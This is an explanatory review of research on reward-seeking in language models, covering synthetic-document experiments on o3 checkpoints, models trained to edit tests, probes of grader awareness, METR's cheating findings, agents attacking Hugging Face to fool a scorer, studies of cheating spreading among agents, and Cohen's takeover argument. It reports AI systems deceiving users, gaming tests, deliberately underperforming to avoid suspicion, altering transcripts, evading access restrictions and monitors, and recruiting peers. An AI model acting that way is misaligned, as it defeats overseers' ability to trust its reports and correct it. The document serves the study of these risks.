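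Højmark and colleagues set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. They included EU law as a control because a model writing code has little reason to think about it. Each copy of the model read about 9,200 documents, half about each party in its pair.

### Models with known loyalties

To check whether the method would always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to serve a particular party. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to serve the grader, the users or the leadership in tasks where the three wanted different things. They kept the attempts in which it complied, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and trained a separate model on the attempts for each party.

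On short programming problems, the method correctly identified the loyalty of all three models. For example, when the grader's preference conflicted with the users', the model loyal to the grader changed its use of comprehensions by 81 points between the two copies. The method did worse on three tests that were more complicated, where the model loyal to users sided slightly with the grader on average.

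Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to that particular model, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the user-loyal model had learned its loyalty least well of the three. Asked directly whom it served, the user-loyal model named users 82 percent of the time, while the grader-loyal model named the grader 99 percent of the time. The user-loyal model's gap had also moved toward users compared with the original model's in every test. This defense is reasonable, but it means that a single gap is a poor guide to a model's loyalty. The method is more convincing when it compares a model before and after some change.

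### What happened during o3's training

The o3 checkpoints allow such a comparison. They come from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues took four of them, from early to late in the run, and trained 36 versions of each, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then measured the style of the code each version wrote in 14 tests.

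On average, the late checkpoint followed the grader more than the early one did, whichever party the grader was paired against. The estimated probability of an increase was almost exactly 1 for all three pairings. The gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to documents about what people want.

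The increase was clearest in the short programming problems and in a test that involved breaking a promise. Results elsewhere were mixed, and in a test that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

After testing quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to a more important behavior, keeping a promise. The model needs a file-editing tool to do its programming task, but a supervisor will grant access only if it promises never to use the tool. The model must then either keep the promise and fail the task or break it and finish. One copy of each checkpoint read that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and another copy read the reverse.

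| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both directions, so its honesty depended on who was said to reward it. In the second case, the documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost, but the model still kept its promise 91 percent of the time. In one transcript from the first case, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, noted that the tests would fail if it stopped, and decided to promise and then use the tool. It called this "explicit deception" in its reasoning and did not tell the user what it had done. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript for its clarity, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but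 not how common it is.

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. It stopped after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents brought the early checkpoint's rate well below where it had started, probably because both discussed honesty at length. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger difference than the early one in a second test, where a model could avoid harmful consequences only by falsifying a report to regulators.

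### Remembering the grader, forgetting everyone else

Later checkpoints might follow the grader more only because they recall the documents more readily. When Højmark and colleagues asked directly who preferred what, all four checkpoints answered accurately, so the later ones had not learned more. But the later ones mentioned the documents more often while working. In ten of the tests, among the attempts with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1 percent at the early checkpoint to 11 percent at the late one.

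To control for this, Højmark and colleagues looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. But this check used very little data. In those ten tests, it kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts, and in several it kept none.

While coding, the models mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and almost never thought about what users or the leadership wanted. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotes, did not recall that the leadership liked double quotes, and used single quotes. A model that doesn't recall its developers' wishes hasn't decided to reject them. Most of the results about style may therefore show that models think of graders very readily, and the promise test is better evidence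 that a model will act against its developers.

Højmark and colleagues also mention an explanation they haven't tested, that a more skilled programmer might associate coding style with graders and evaluation because both belong to software engineering. They suggest a test in which the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with coding. If the model still favored the grader, this explanation would fail. The promise test is already evidence against it, since keeping one's word isn't part of software engineering.

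### Training a model to cheat

Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied Højmark and colleagues with two models that had learned to cheat. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files. The documents about the grader never mentioned this trick, so learning it alone would have given a model no reason to follow the grader's style preferences.

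| Model | Average shift toward the grader before learning to cheat | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions in short programming problems, averaged over the grader's contests with the other three parties. The other two styles followed the same pattern. The difference between the models also matches what Redwood saw during training, when gpt-oss-120b learned to pursue reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. Part of the reason Kimi K2.5 responded less may be that the documents were about OpenAI, which did not make Kimi.

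This result is the paper's strongest evidence that learning to cheat makes a model care more about its grader in general, because the models came from another organization, their training was known, and the shift was large. It may also explain why cheating spread to tool deception in the o3-mini experiment, since a model that attends to what a grader will accept can use that habit in many tasks. But OpenAI's researchers did not measure whether o3-mini came to care more about its grader, so this explanation is a guess.

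The effect on gpt-oss-120b extended to questions unrelated to coding tasks. When Højmark and colleagues asked the cheating model in a plain conversation which style a party preferred, it sometimes acted as if the answer were in a file. In 23 of 96 attempts it gave no usable answer, typically because it tried to search a repository or the web, which it couldn't access.

### A cheaper test gave a different answer

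Højmark and colleagues also tried to change models' beliefs in a much simpler way, by putting the grader's preference in the prompt. The results cast some doubt on their conclusion about o3.

In a first check, the prompt-based test correctly identified which party a model had been told to put above all others. The test also showed that both the early and late o3 checkpoints leaned toward the grader, but the lean did not consistently increase between them. When the preferences appeared in the parts of the prompt reserved for the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint leaned further toward the grader than the late one. When they appeared in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users grew from 56 to 69 points between the early and late checkpoints, while its advantage over the leadership went from 50 to 48.

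Højmark and colleagues think that models recognize the stated conflict as a test. In one attempt, the late o3 checkpoint considered siding with the leadership "even if it reduces grade", because the exercise might be testing whether it would. Such reasoning became more common as o3's training went on. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later, safety-trained OpenAI model, favored the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over the leadership. After one line was added encouraging it to think about being tested, it instead favored users over the grader by 5 points and the leadership by 9. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make it respond less to any preference in a prompt.

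These are good reasons to distrust the prompt-based test, and they show how hard reward-seeking will be to measure in models that know about testing. But Højmark and colleagues also treat the test's failure to show the increase they expected as evidence against it. Both methods could identify a loyalty the researchers had planted, and they disagree only about o3, where nobody knows the right answer. There is a strong argument for believing the documents, which leave no conflict in the prompt for a model to notice, but it doesn't independently confirm that reward-seeking rose.

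The models also showed few signs of doubting the documents. Højmark and colleagues had other models scan about 80,000 attempts for suspicion that the information was false, then read the most suspicious attempts themselves. They found one case of doubt, in a model that had learned to cheat. However, a model could have doubts that it doesn't write down.

### How far the results reach

The o3 evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and OpenAI had not yet given these checkpoints any safety training. We therefore can't infer from the late checkpoint's 87 percent how often the released o3 would break a promise. The result does show that reinforcement learning for capability can produce behavior that safety training then has to address. The tests also mostly used short programming tasks, whereas the arguments about loss of control concern systems that plan over long periods.

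Another difficulty is that these experiments draw conclusions about a model from a version trained further on millions of words of invented documents. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents change only the beliefs they describe, but they did not compare the two models broadly on unrelated subjects. There is some reason to doubt this assumption. Redwood's gpt-oss-120b had learned to edit test files, but after training on the documents it did so in only 2 percent of attempts, the same rate as the model that had never learned to cheat. It still cheated in another way, by writing programs that gave a wrong answer wherever an impossible test required one. Such a test passed 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the unmodified model.

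The measurement was fairly stable. Højmark and colleagues retrained a smaller model five times on different selections of documents, and its use of comprehensions was between 82 and 86 percent each time, although the selections overlapped heavily. They had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero on an unfamiliar model might mean that the model doesn't seek reward or only that the training on the documents didn't work.

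### Following the grader without touching it

Turner would concede only if a system preferred reward without the task to the task without reward, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise did neither. It broke the promise in order to finish its programming task, so it did not have to choose between the task and the reward it expected. It acted on a belief about the grader but did not try to influence the grader.

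Redwood's models come closer, because they edited the tests that determined their reward. This is hard to classify, as is rewriting a timer to report zero. But training had rewarded exactly this behavior many times, and nobody offered the models a clear choice between reward and finished work across varied tasks. The models that graded themselves raised their own reward signal, but only because Africa and Ting had made the signal part of the models' answers. None of the experiments shows a model that set out, unprompted, to take and keep control of its reward.

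Højmark and colleagues' definition also doesn't specify why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to keep training from changing some other goal, like the schemers Carlsmith describes. The late o3 checkpoint's results fit either explanation.

A model that follows its grader can be hard to correct. Researchers could correct the agent that ran past the coin by moving the coin during training, so that the agent lost reward when it ran past. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward never loses reward this way. If developers train it not to lie, it may learn only that graders check for lies in situations like those in training. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work involving some of the same researchers, in which training against deception carried over to new situations significantly less well when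 the model was more aware of its graders.

Safety tests have the same problem, because a model that wants a good score will try to get one there too. Its behavior is hardest to predict when nobody is grading it, because it then has no approval to pursue. A model that sought approval only to protect another goal would have no reason to keep behaving well once its graders could no longer interfere.

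## Do frontier models go after their graders in practice?

The experiments on o3 and gpt-oss-120b changed the models before measuring them. Developers and outside investigators have also studied frontier models, the most capable of their time, without planting beliefs in them or teaching them to cheat. Some of these models thought about graders that nobody had mentioned, and in July 2026 a large group of agents tried to deceive the program that scored them.

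One act can be evidence of more than one of these things. Hard-coding the expected answer into a program is specification gaming whatever the motive, and it is also reward-seeking if the model did it because of what it believed about the grader.

### Signs of a grader inside Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the tests it ran before release, notes that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded. According to Højmark and colleagues, who summarize Anthropic's system cards, early training snapshots speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check and tailored their answers to it.

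Anthropic also monitored the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to each word. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes that Anthropic sampled, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. These were training episodes, so the model was right that a grader existed. The result shows that the model represents its grader, but reward-seeking also requires the model to act in order to get a high grade. Anthropic thought the effects on behavior were modest but called the trend worth watching.

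The evidence about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, goes further. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a concept from the activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the network, a probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ chosen so that $s$ is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Højmark and colleagues report that Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that are hard to cheat in. This distinction grew during training, and so did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders.

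A probe can't show whether the model uses what it represents. To find out, researchers can steer the model by subtracting a direction $v$ from its activations while it works:

$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

When Anthropic steered against $v$, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. If $v$ stands for the grader, the model's representation of the grader was probably affecting its behavior.

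This is good evidence of reward-seeking, because it suggests that the model earned some of its reward by attending to the grader. The drop in reward is less conclusive by itself, since steering can impair abilities the task requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, describes the effect of steering as a change in how the model communicates in coding environments. Neither this finding nor the one about Opus 4.8 involves reward tampering.

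An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. According to Højmark and colleagues, it then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Using the answers was specification gaming, but making the solution worse was reward-seeking, since Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a grader. The model gave up part of its score to avoid getting caught, so it wasn't simply maximizing its score.

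All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models. The company has published unflattering findings, but outsiders can't repeat the probing and steering without the models' weights.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

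In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests METR was withholding. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both are specification gaming, and they also suggest reward-seeking, because the model searched for the check instead of stumbling on a shortcut. But a model might have learned in training that hidden tests are useful to find without caring about graders more generally. METR describes the model reading the check, not altering it, so neither case is tampering.

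METR normally counts cheating as failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on that choice.

| How METR treats an attempt that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person about 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40 percent, which puts the model's horizon below 16 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 57 percent (4 of 7), and counting them as successes gives 70 percent, both of which put the horizon above 16 hours. Few test tasks are this long, so a handful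 of disputed attempts can change the estimate a lot.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. If cheating becomes more common, it will therefore be harder to tell how capable a model is, whatever its motive.

METR thinks the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the cheating rate. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card.

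### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and return a secret string, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible.

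OpenAI at first reported that the agents were trying to get answers, and The Decoder described its account as saying that they broke in to steal solutions for the benchmark. In August 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked.

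The agents were probably looking mainly for a way to fool the scorer, not for answers. They already had a way to produce the flags, and many were confident that their task was impossible to solve as intended. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcript of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They hoped that material from other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. Their interest in the attack fell sharply when many of their runs ended and the search had found nothing useful for this.

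The attack was specification gaming, because it was part of a larger effort to pass the test without solving it. It was also reward-seeking, because the agents reasoned at length about what the scorer would accept and acted on those beliefs. At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' data expressed clear interest in altering their own transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason was always to trick the automated scorer rather than people. Everitt and colleagues would class this as attempted input tampering, since the agents expected the scorer to read the transcripts. The investigators found small tests in which agents had altered parts of their records, but no case where this earned an agent a passing score.

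This case comes closest to Cohen's argument, but the agents were trying to pass one test, and nothing in the report suggests that they aimed to keep control of the scorer afterward. The runs were also evaluations, so the scores would presumably not have been used to train the agents. An agent that tries hard for such a score may have learned in training to satisfy whatever grader it faces, whether or not any reward follows.

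Some agents also risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something. Agents that acted as recruiters looked for others with little of their budget left. One told its target that, with no score left to lose, the target could help save hundreds of others. The investigators found that agents knew the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators did not have the scope to examine whether this explained the agents' behavior.

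The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Most transcripts were too long to read closely, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. That model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, and the investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not query the internal model behind the other 95 percent or so. OpenAI could also redact private information, though the investigators say they disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. The claim that agents wanted to help their peers therefore deserves more caution than the claim that they wanted to understand the scorer, which their actions support more directly.

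The investigation's scope did not include how training produced these motives. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for independent investigators to examine this after serious incidents.

### Does one agent's cheating spread to others?

The agents in the Hugging Face attack saw what others were doing and quickly joined in, so imitation might explain some cheating that looks like reward seeking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, using six frontier models. He wrote down the design and predictions for each experiment before running it. He counts 20,111 agents, but an agent that worked for several rounds is counted once per round. About 80 percent of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

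Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. Agents were instructed not to change the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by having its program return the wrong answer.

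Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would lead to more cheating in both the first round and later ones. When Vaid controlled what the record contained, one accepted cheat still raised the same model's cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent.

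The table compares conditions from several of the experiments.

| What gpt-5.6-luna saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record and no sentence about acceptance | 6 percent |
| An empty record and the sentence about acceptance | 44 percent |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 96 percent |
| The same cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68 percent |
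| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34 percent |

Imitation can't explain the difference between the first two rows, because there was no cheat to imitate. The agents cheated more after learning what the system would accept, as one would expect of a reward-seeking model. In another experiment, also with no cheat to copy, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

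Imitation explains more of what happens once a cheat is visible. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat shows other agents code that passes when every correct solution fails. Agents could also run the visible tests themselves, so a cheat that the reviewer had rejected would still have looked like a way to pass. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

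Vaid also suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. To check this, he added a note to the record that the test was faulty. This cut copying from 86 to 44 percent among gpt-4.1 agents, but only from 95 to 81 percent among gpt-5.6-luna agents. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had no reason to change, because the faulty test still decided what the system accepted, so the gpt-4.1 result fits permission better than reward-seeking. The sentence about acceptance could also have worked as permission, so the 44 percent in the second row isn't conclusive evidence of reward-seeking.

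None of the experiments trained the models, so a teammate's cheat can't have given the agents a new goal the way reinforcement learning might. The effect also shrank when the context was gone. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

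Some models often cheat before hearing about a peer's cheating, so imitation can explain little of it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) describes teams in which one agent posted a message about its own cheating after every agent had run the tests once. By then, 86.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had hard-coded the answer that the contradictory test expected. The figure was 67.8 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi, 3.3 percent for Google's Gemini and zero for Claude. The peer's message affected the models that were still deciding what to do, and the study found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the other agents.

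Claude Opus 5.5 also never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so seeing that a cheat works doesn't lead every frontier model to cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which developer's models cheat more may depend on the setting.

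The cheating in these experiments was mostly specification gaming. The tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments show how readily a model cheats when it can't pass honestly, but not how often that situation arises in real use.

### Reports from ordinary use

ExploitGym and Vaid's problems both contained tasks that no honest agent could pass. In ordinary use, an agent can usually ask its user for help, and often no program scores the result. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also reports that grader awareness is lower in deployment settings than in training. That is reassuring if the model behaves well when it isn't thinking about graders, which the finding alone doesn't show.

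User complaints provide some evidence about ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts about misbehaving AI agents and uses a language model to sort them into categories that can overlap. Of its 3,607 published reports, 43.4 percent concern overeagerness, 6.0 percent concern reward hacking, and 1.2 percent concern tampering with tests.

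Nobody has verified these reports. They also can't show how often agents cheat, because the site has no record of how many tasks agents completed without a complaint. Users are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a program that passes its tests only because the agent cheated, so the low share of reward-hacking reports is weak evidence that reward hacking is rare. A user who sees that an agent changed a test also can't tell whether the agent wanted approval or was trying to finish the job.

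### What a model writes about its motives

Investigators often infer a model's motives from the reasoning it writes before it acts. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning was unusually frank, even while they worked to disguise their actions. But the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of attempts, more often than they wrote about graders in their reasoning. So in at least some attempts, the model's actions were better evidence of its motive than its reasoning was.

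METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had avoided training the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, and had shared with METR several incidents that its monitoring caught. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behavior, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But in one kind of incident OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection.

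Vaid cites an experiment that shows how this could happen. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's reasoning to detect cheating on coding tasks, then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

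## Which steps of the reward argument still hold for language-model assistants?

Cohen's argument concerns an agent that sees its reward, works out where the reward comes from, and plans far enough ahead to keep people from interfering with it. Present-day assistants differ from that agent in almost all of these respects.

| What the argument assumes | What is true of an assistant | Does the step hold? |
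|---|---|---|
| The agent sees its reward and learns from it | It normally gets no reward while people use it | Mostly fails |
| It cares about reward over a long future | Training episodes end, and each is scored separately | Fails when episodes are short |
| It has no strong bias toward the intended goal | It starts as a model of human writing | Unsettled |
| Its work rewards long preparation | Its horizon depends on the tasks in its training, which are getting longer | Becoming truer |
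| It can out-plan the people who might stop it | It plans in part and loses track of instructions | Fails today, but becoming truer |

### Reward that the model never sees

Cohen conceded that an agent that no longer sees its reward can't test where the reward comes from. An assistant in ordinary use sees no reward, and even in training it may never receive the reward as input.

But a language model may not need the test. It has read about reward models and unit tests, so even before it receives any score, it can believe that a program scores its work. The o3 checkpoints changed their behavior after further training, without reward, on documents about what a grader scores highly.

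The assistant lacks the agent's reason for caring about reward. Reward was that agent's only guide, whereas an assistant has a user's request and knows a great deal about what such requests mean. Knowing that a program computes its score doesn't give the assistant a reason to want a high one, so that reason would have to come from training.

This step could also become truer if developers keep training models while people use them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes how developers might do this deliberately to keep a reward-seeking model well behaved after release.

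### How long is an episode?

An agent that wants reward only for its current episode has no reason to seek reward in the next one. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode can be smaller or larger than a conversation. If developers score a model separately for checking its own work, the checking is a separate episode. If they give one score to the combined result of many sessions, those sessions are one episode.

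Much of Cohen's argument fails when episodes are short. In the numerical example with the camera, the agent gained by testing its hypothesis only if it maximized reward over more than 80 steps, so an agent with 50-step episodes would never run the test. Taking control would require far longer episodes. Redwood Research thinks a model that receives its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to disempower anyone before the reward arrives. A takeover is much more plausible if the model treats its entire deployment as one episode.

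A model might even care about less than an episode. With a single reward $r$ at the end of an attempt, at step $T$, the return on an action at step $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r,$$

which equals $r$ for every action if there is no discounting. A model that wants the highest return on its current action therefore behaves just like one that wants the highest reward for the episode, and training can't tell them apart. The difference matters for a takeover, which would take many actions. If each action served only itself, the later ones would have no selfish reason to share the reward with the earlier ones that made it possible. Redwood Research takes little comfort from this, because whichever actions ended up in control of the reward could repay the others at almost no cost.

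### Longer tasks and more persistent models

Developers are now giving models longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI says such models may work for hours, days or weeks. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

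Previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it was told to share its results only inside the company, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for publication. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then published the results. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and hid part of what it was doing from an automatic check.

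Both cases are evidence about planning and persistence, but only the second has much to do with a grader. The model that published its results was following an instruction, though not the one its users wanted it to prioritize. Its behavior was goal-directed, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the goal was reward. Long tasks can therefore make an assistant harder to stop without making Cohen's account of its motive more accurate.

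Long tasks could also make the reward argument more accurate. If a model works for a week and gets one score at the end, its episode lasts a week, and early preparation that helps on the fifth day can raise its score. How long developers train a model on such tasks and how they divide up the reward matter more for this argument than how long the model can keep working.

These assistants still plan only partially. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. This might hinder a model with a hidden plan, but a model that remembers its task and forgets a restriction can do harm without one. OpenAI says that training the model to remember its instructions better kept it aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions, because a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

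When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before its July 20 post. This evidence is a company's report on its own model and covers a few weeks of limited use. That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

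### Does staying close to human writing help?

Developers often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, the network that pretraining produces. The base model is a model of people, so if people would almost never seize a computer to raise a score, a model that has to stay close to it should almost never do so either. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this protection may fail for advanced agents.

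The penalty measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the base policy $\beta$ by a quantity called the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Suppose the base model would do something about once in 22,000 attempts, and the trained model always does it. The divergence is $\ln 22{,}000 \approx 10$ nats. A model limited to 10 nats for a whole conversation can make one such change. If the change makes everything that follows easy for the base model to predict, the rest of the conversation adds almost no divergence.

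Closeness to the base model also doesn't guarantee closeness to people. Suppose people never take some action, but the base model, which imitates them imperfectly, takes it once in 1,000 attempts. A trained model that matches the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because the formula divides by the probability that people take the action, which is zero.

Cohen and colleagues' main argument is about situations nobody has faced before. A careful predictor can't be certain what people would do in them, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then find the action that earns the most reward and make it common.

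To work out how much probability such an option gets, they assume an ideal predictor that favors short computer programs. Take any program that predicts people well. Add a clause telling it to switch to a plan with nearly the highest possible reward once some event $E$ occurs. As long as $E$ has never happened, the altered program fits all the evidence as well as the original does. If the clause is $\Delta$ bits long, the predictor gives the altered program at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original, so an agent can follow the plan after $E$ at a total cost of at most $\Delta$ bits of divergence. The length is

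$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the agent's objective, and $d$ is a small constant. The term $v\xi$ is a number required in the search for the plan, and is the hardest to interpret. An objective that just adds up rewards takes very little code, and $E$ can be any simple, unprecedented event. If the clause came to 50 bits, the penalty would be at most 50 bits, or about 35 nats, however long the agent followed the plan.

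This bound does not include the number of people the base model learned from or how well they behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to the trouble self-driving cars have with road conditions that never appeared in enormous sets of training data.

Researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy of the model played a student, and the agent, which started from the same model, played a teacher. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The researchers fixed the agent's total divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

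With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. It used the budget for this at the start, after which both teacher and student stayed silent and the agent received a reward of 0.5 for each empty reply. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget to move toward the same behavior, with moderate success. When conversations were longer but the total budget was unchanged, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

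GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the transcripts in pairs. It preferred the base model to the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7 percent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one conversation in 22,000 in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behavior than its budget suggests.

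The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can redirect a base model toward simple behavior that people would almost never show. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't confirm that the plans with the highest reward are simple in general. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, and the silent teacher gamed its task without tampering with the program that scored it. The theorem describes a predictor that no computer could run, so it's unclear how far it applies to real base models. Still, the theorem weakens the assumption that a human-like starting point is enough.

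Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator instead. Suppose two hypotheses about a person both fit the evidence. Under the first, she does the work with probability 0.9 and tampers with probability 0.1. Under the second, she always does the work. The cautious imitator gives each action the lower of its two probabilities, 0.9 for working and 0 for tampering, and asks a person for help in the remaining tenth of cases. An agent kept close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person, provided that the true hypothesis is among those considered. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues admit that it might limit how far an agent could surpass people.

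### What would a reward-seeker do when nobody grades it?

If training does produce a model that pursues its grader's approval, its behavior in use depends on how it acts without a grader. Redwood Research treats reward-seekers as one kind of "fitness-seeker", its term for a model that aims for whatever training and selection favor. Such a model might seek reward, the return on a single action, or being chosen for deployment.

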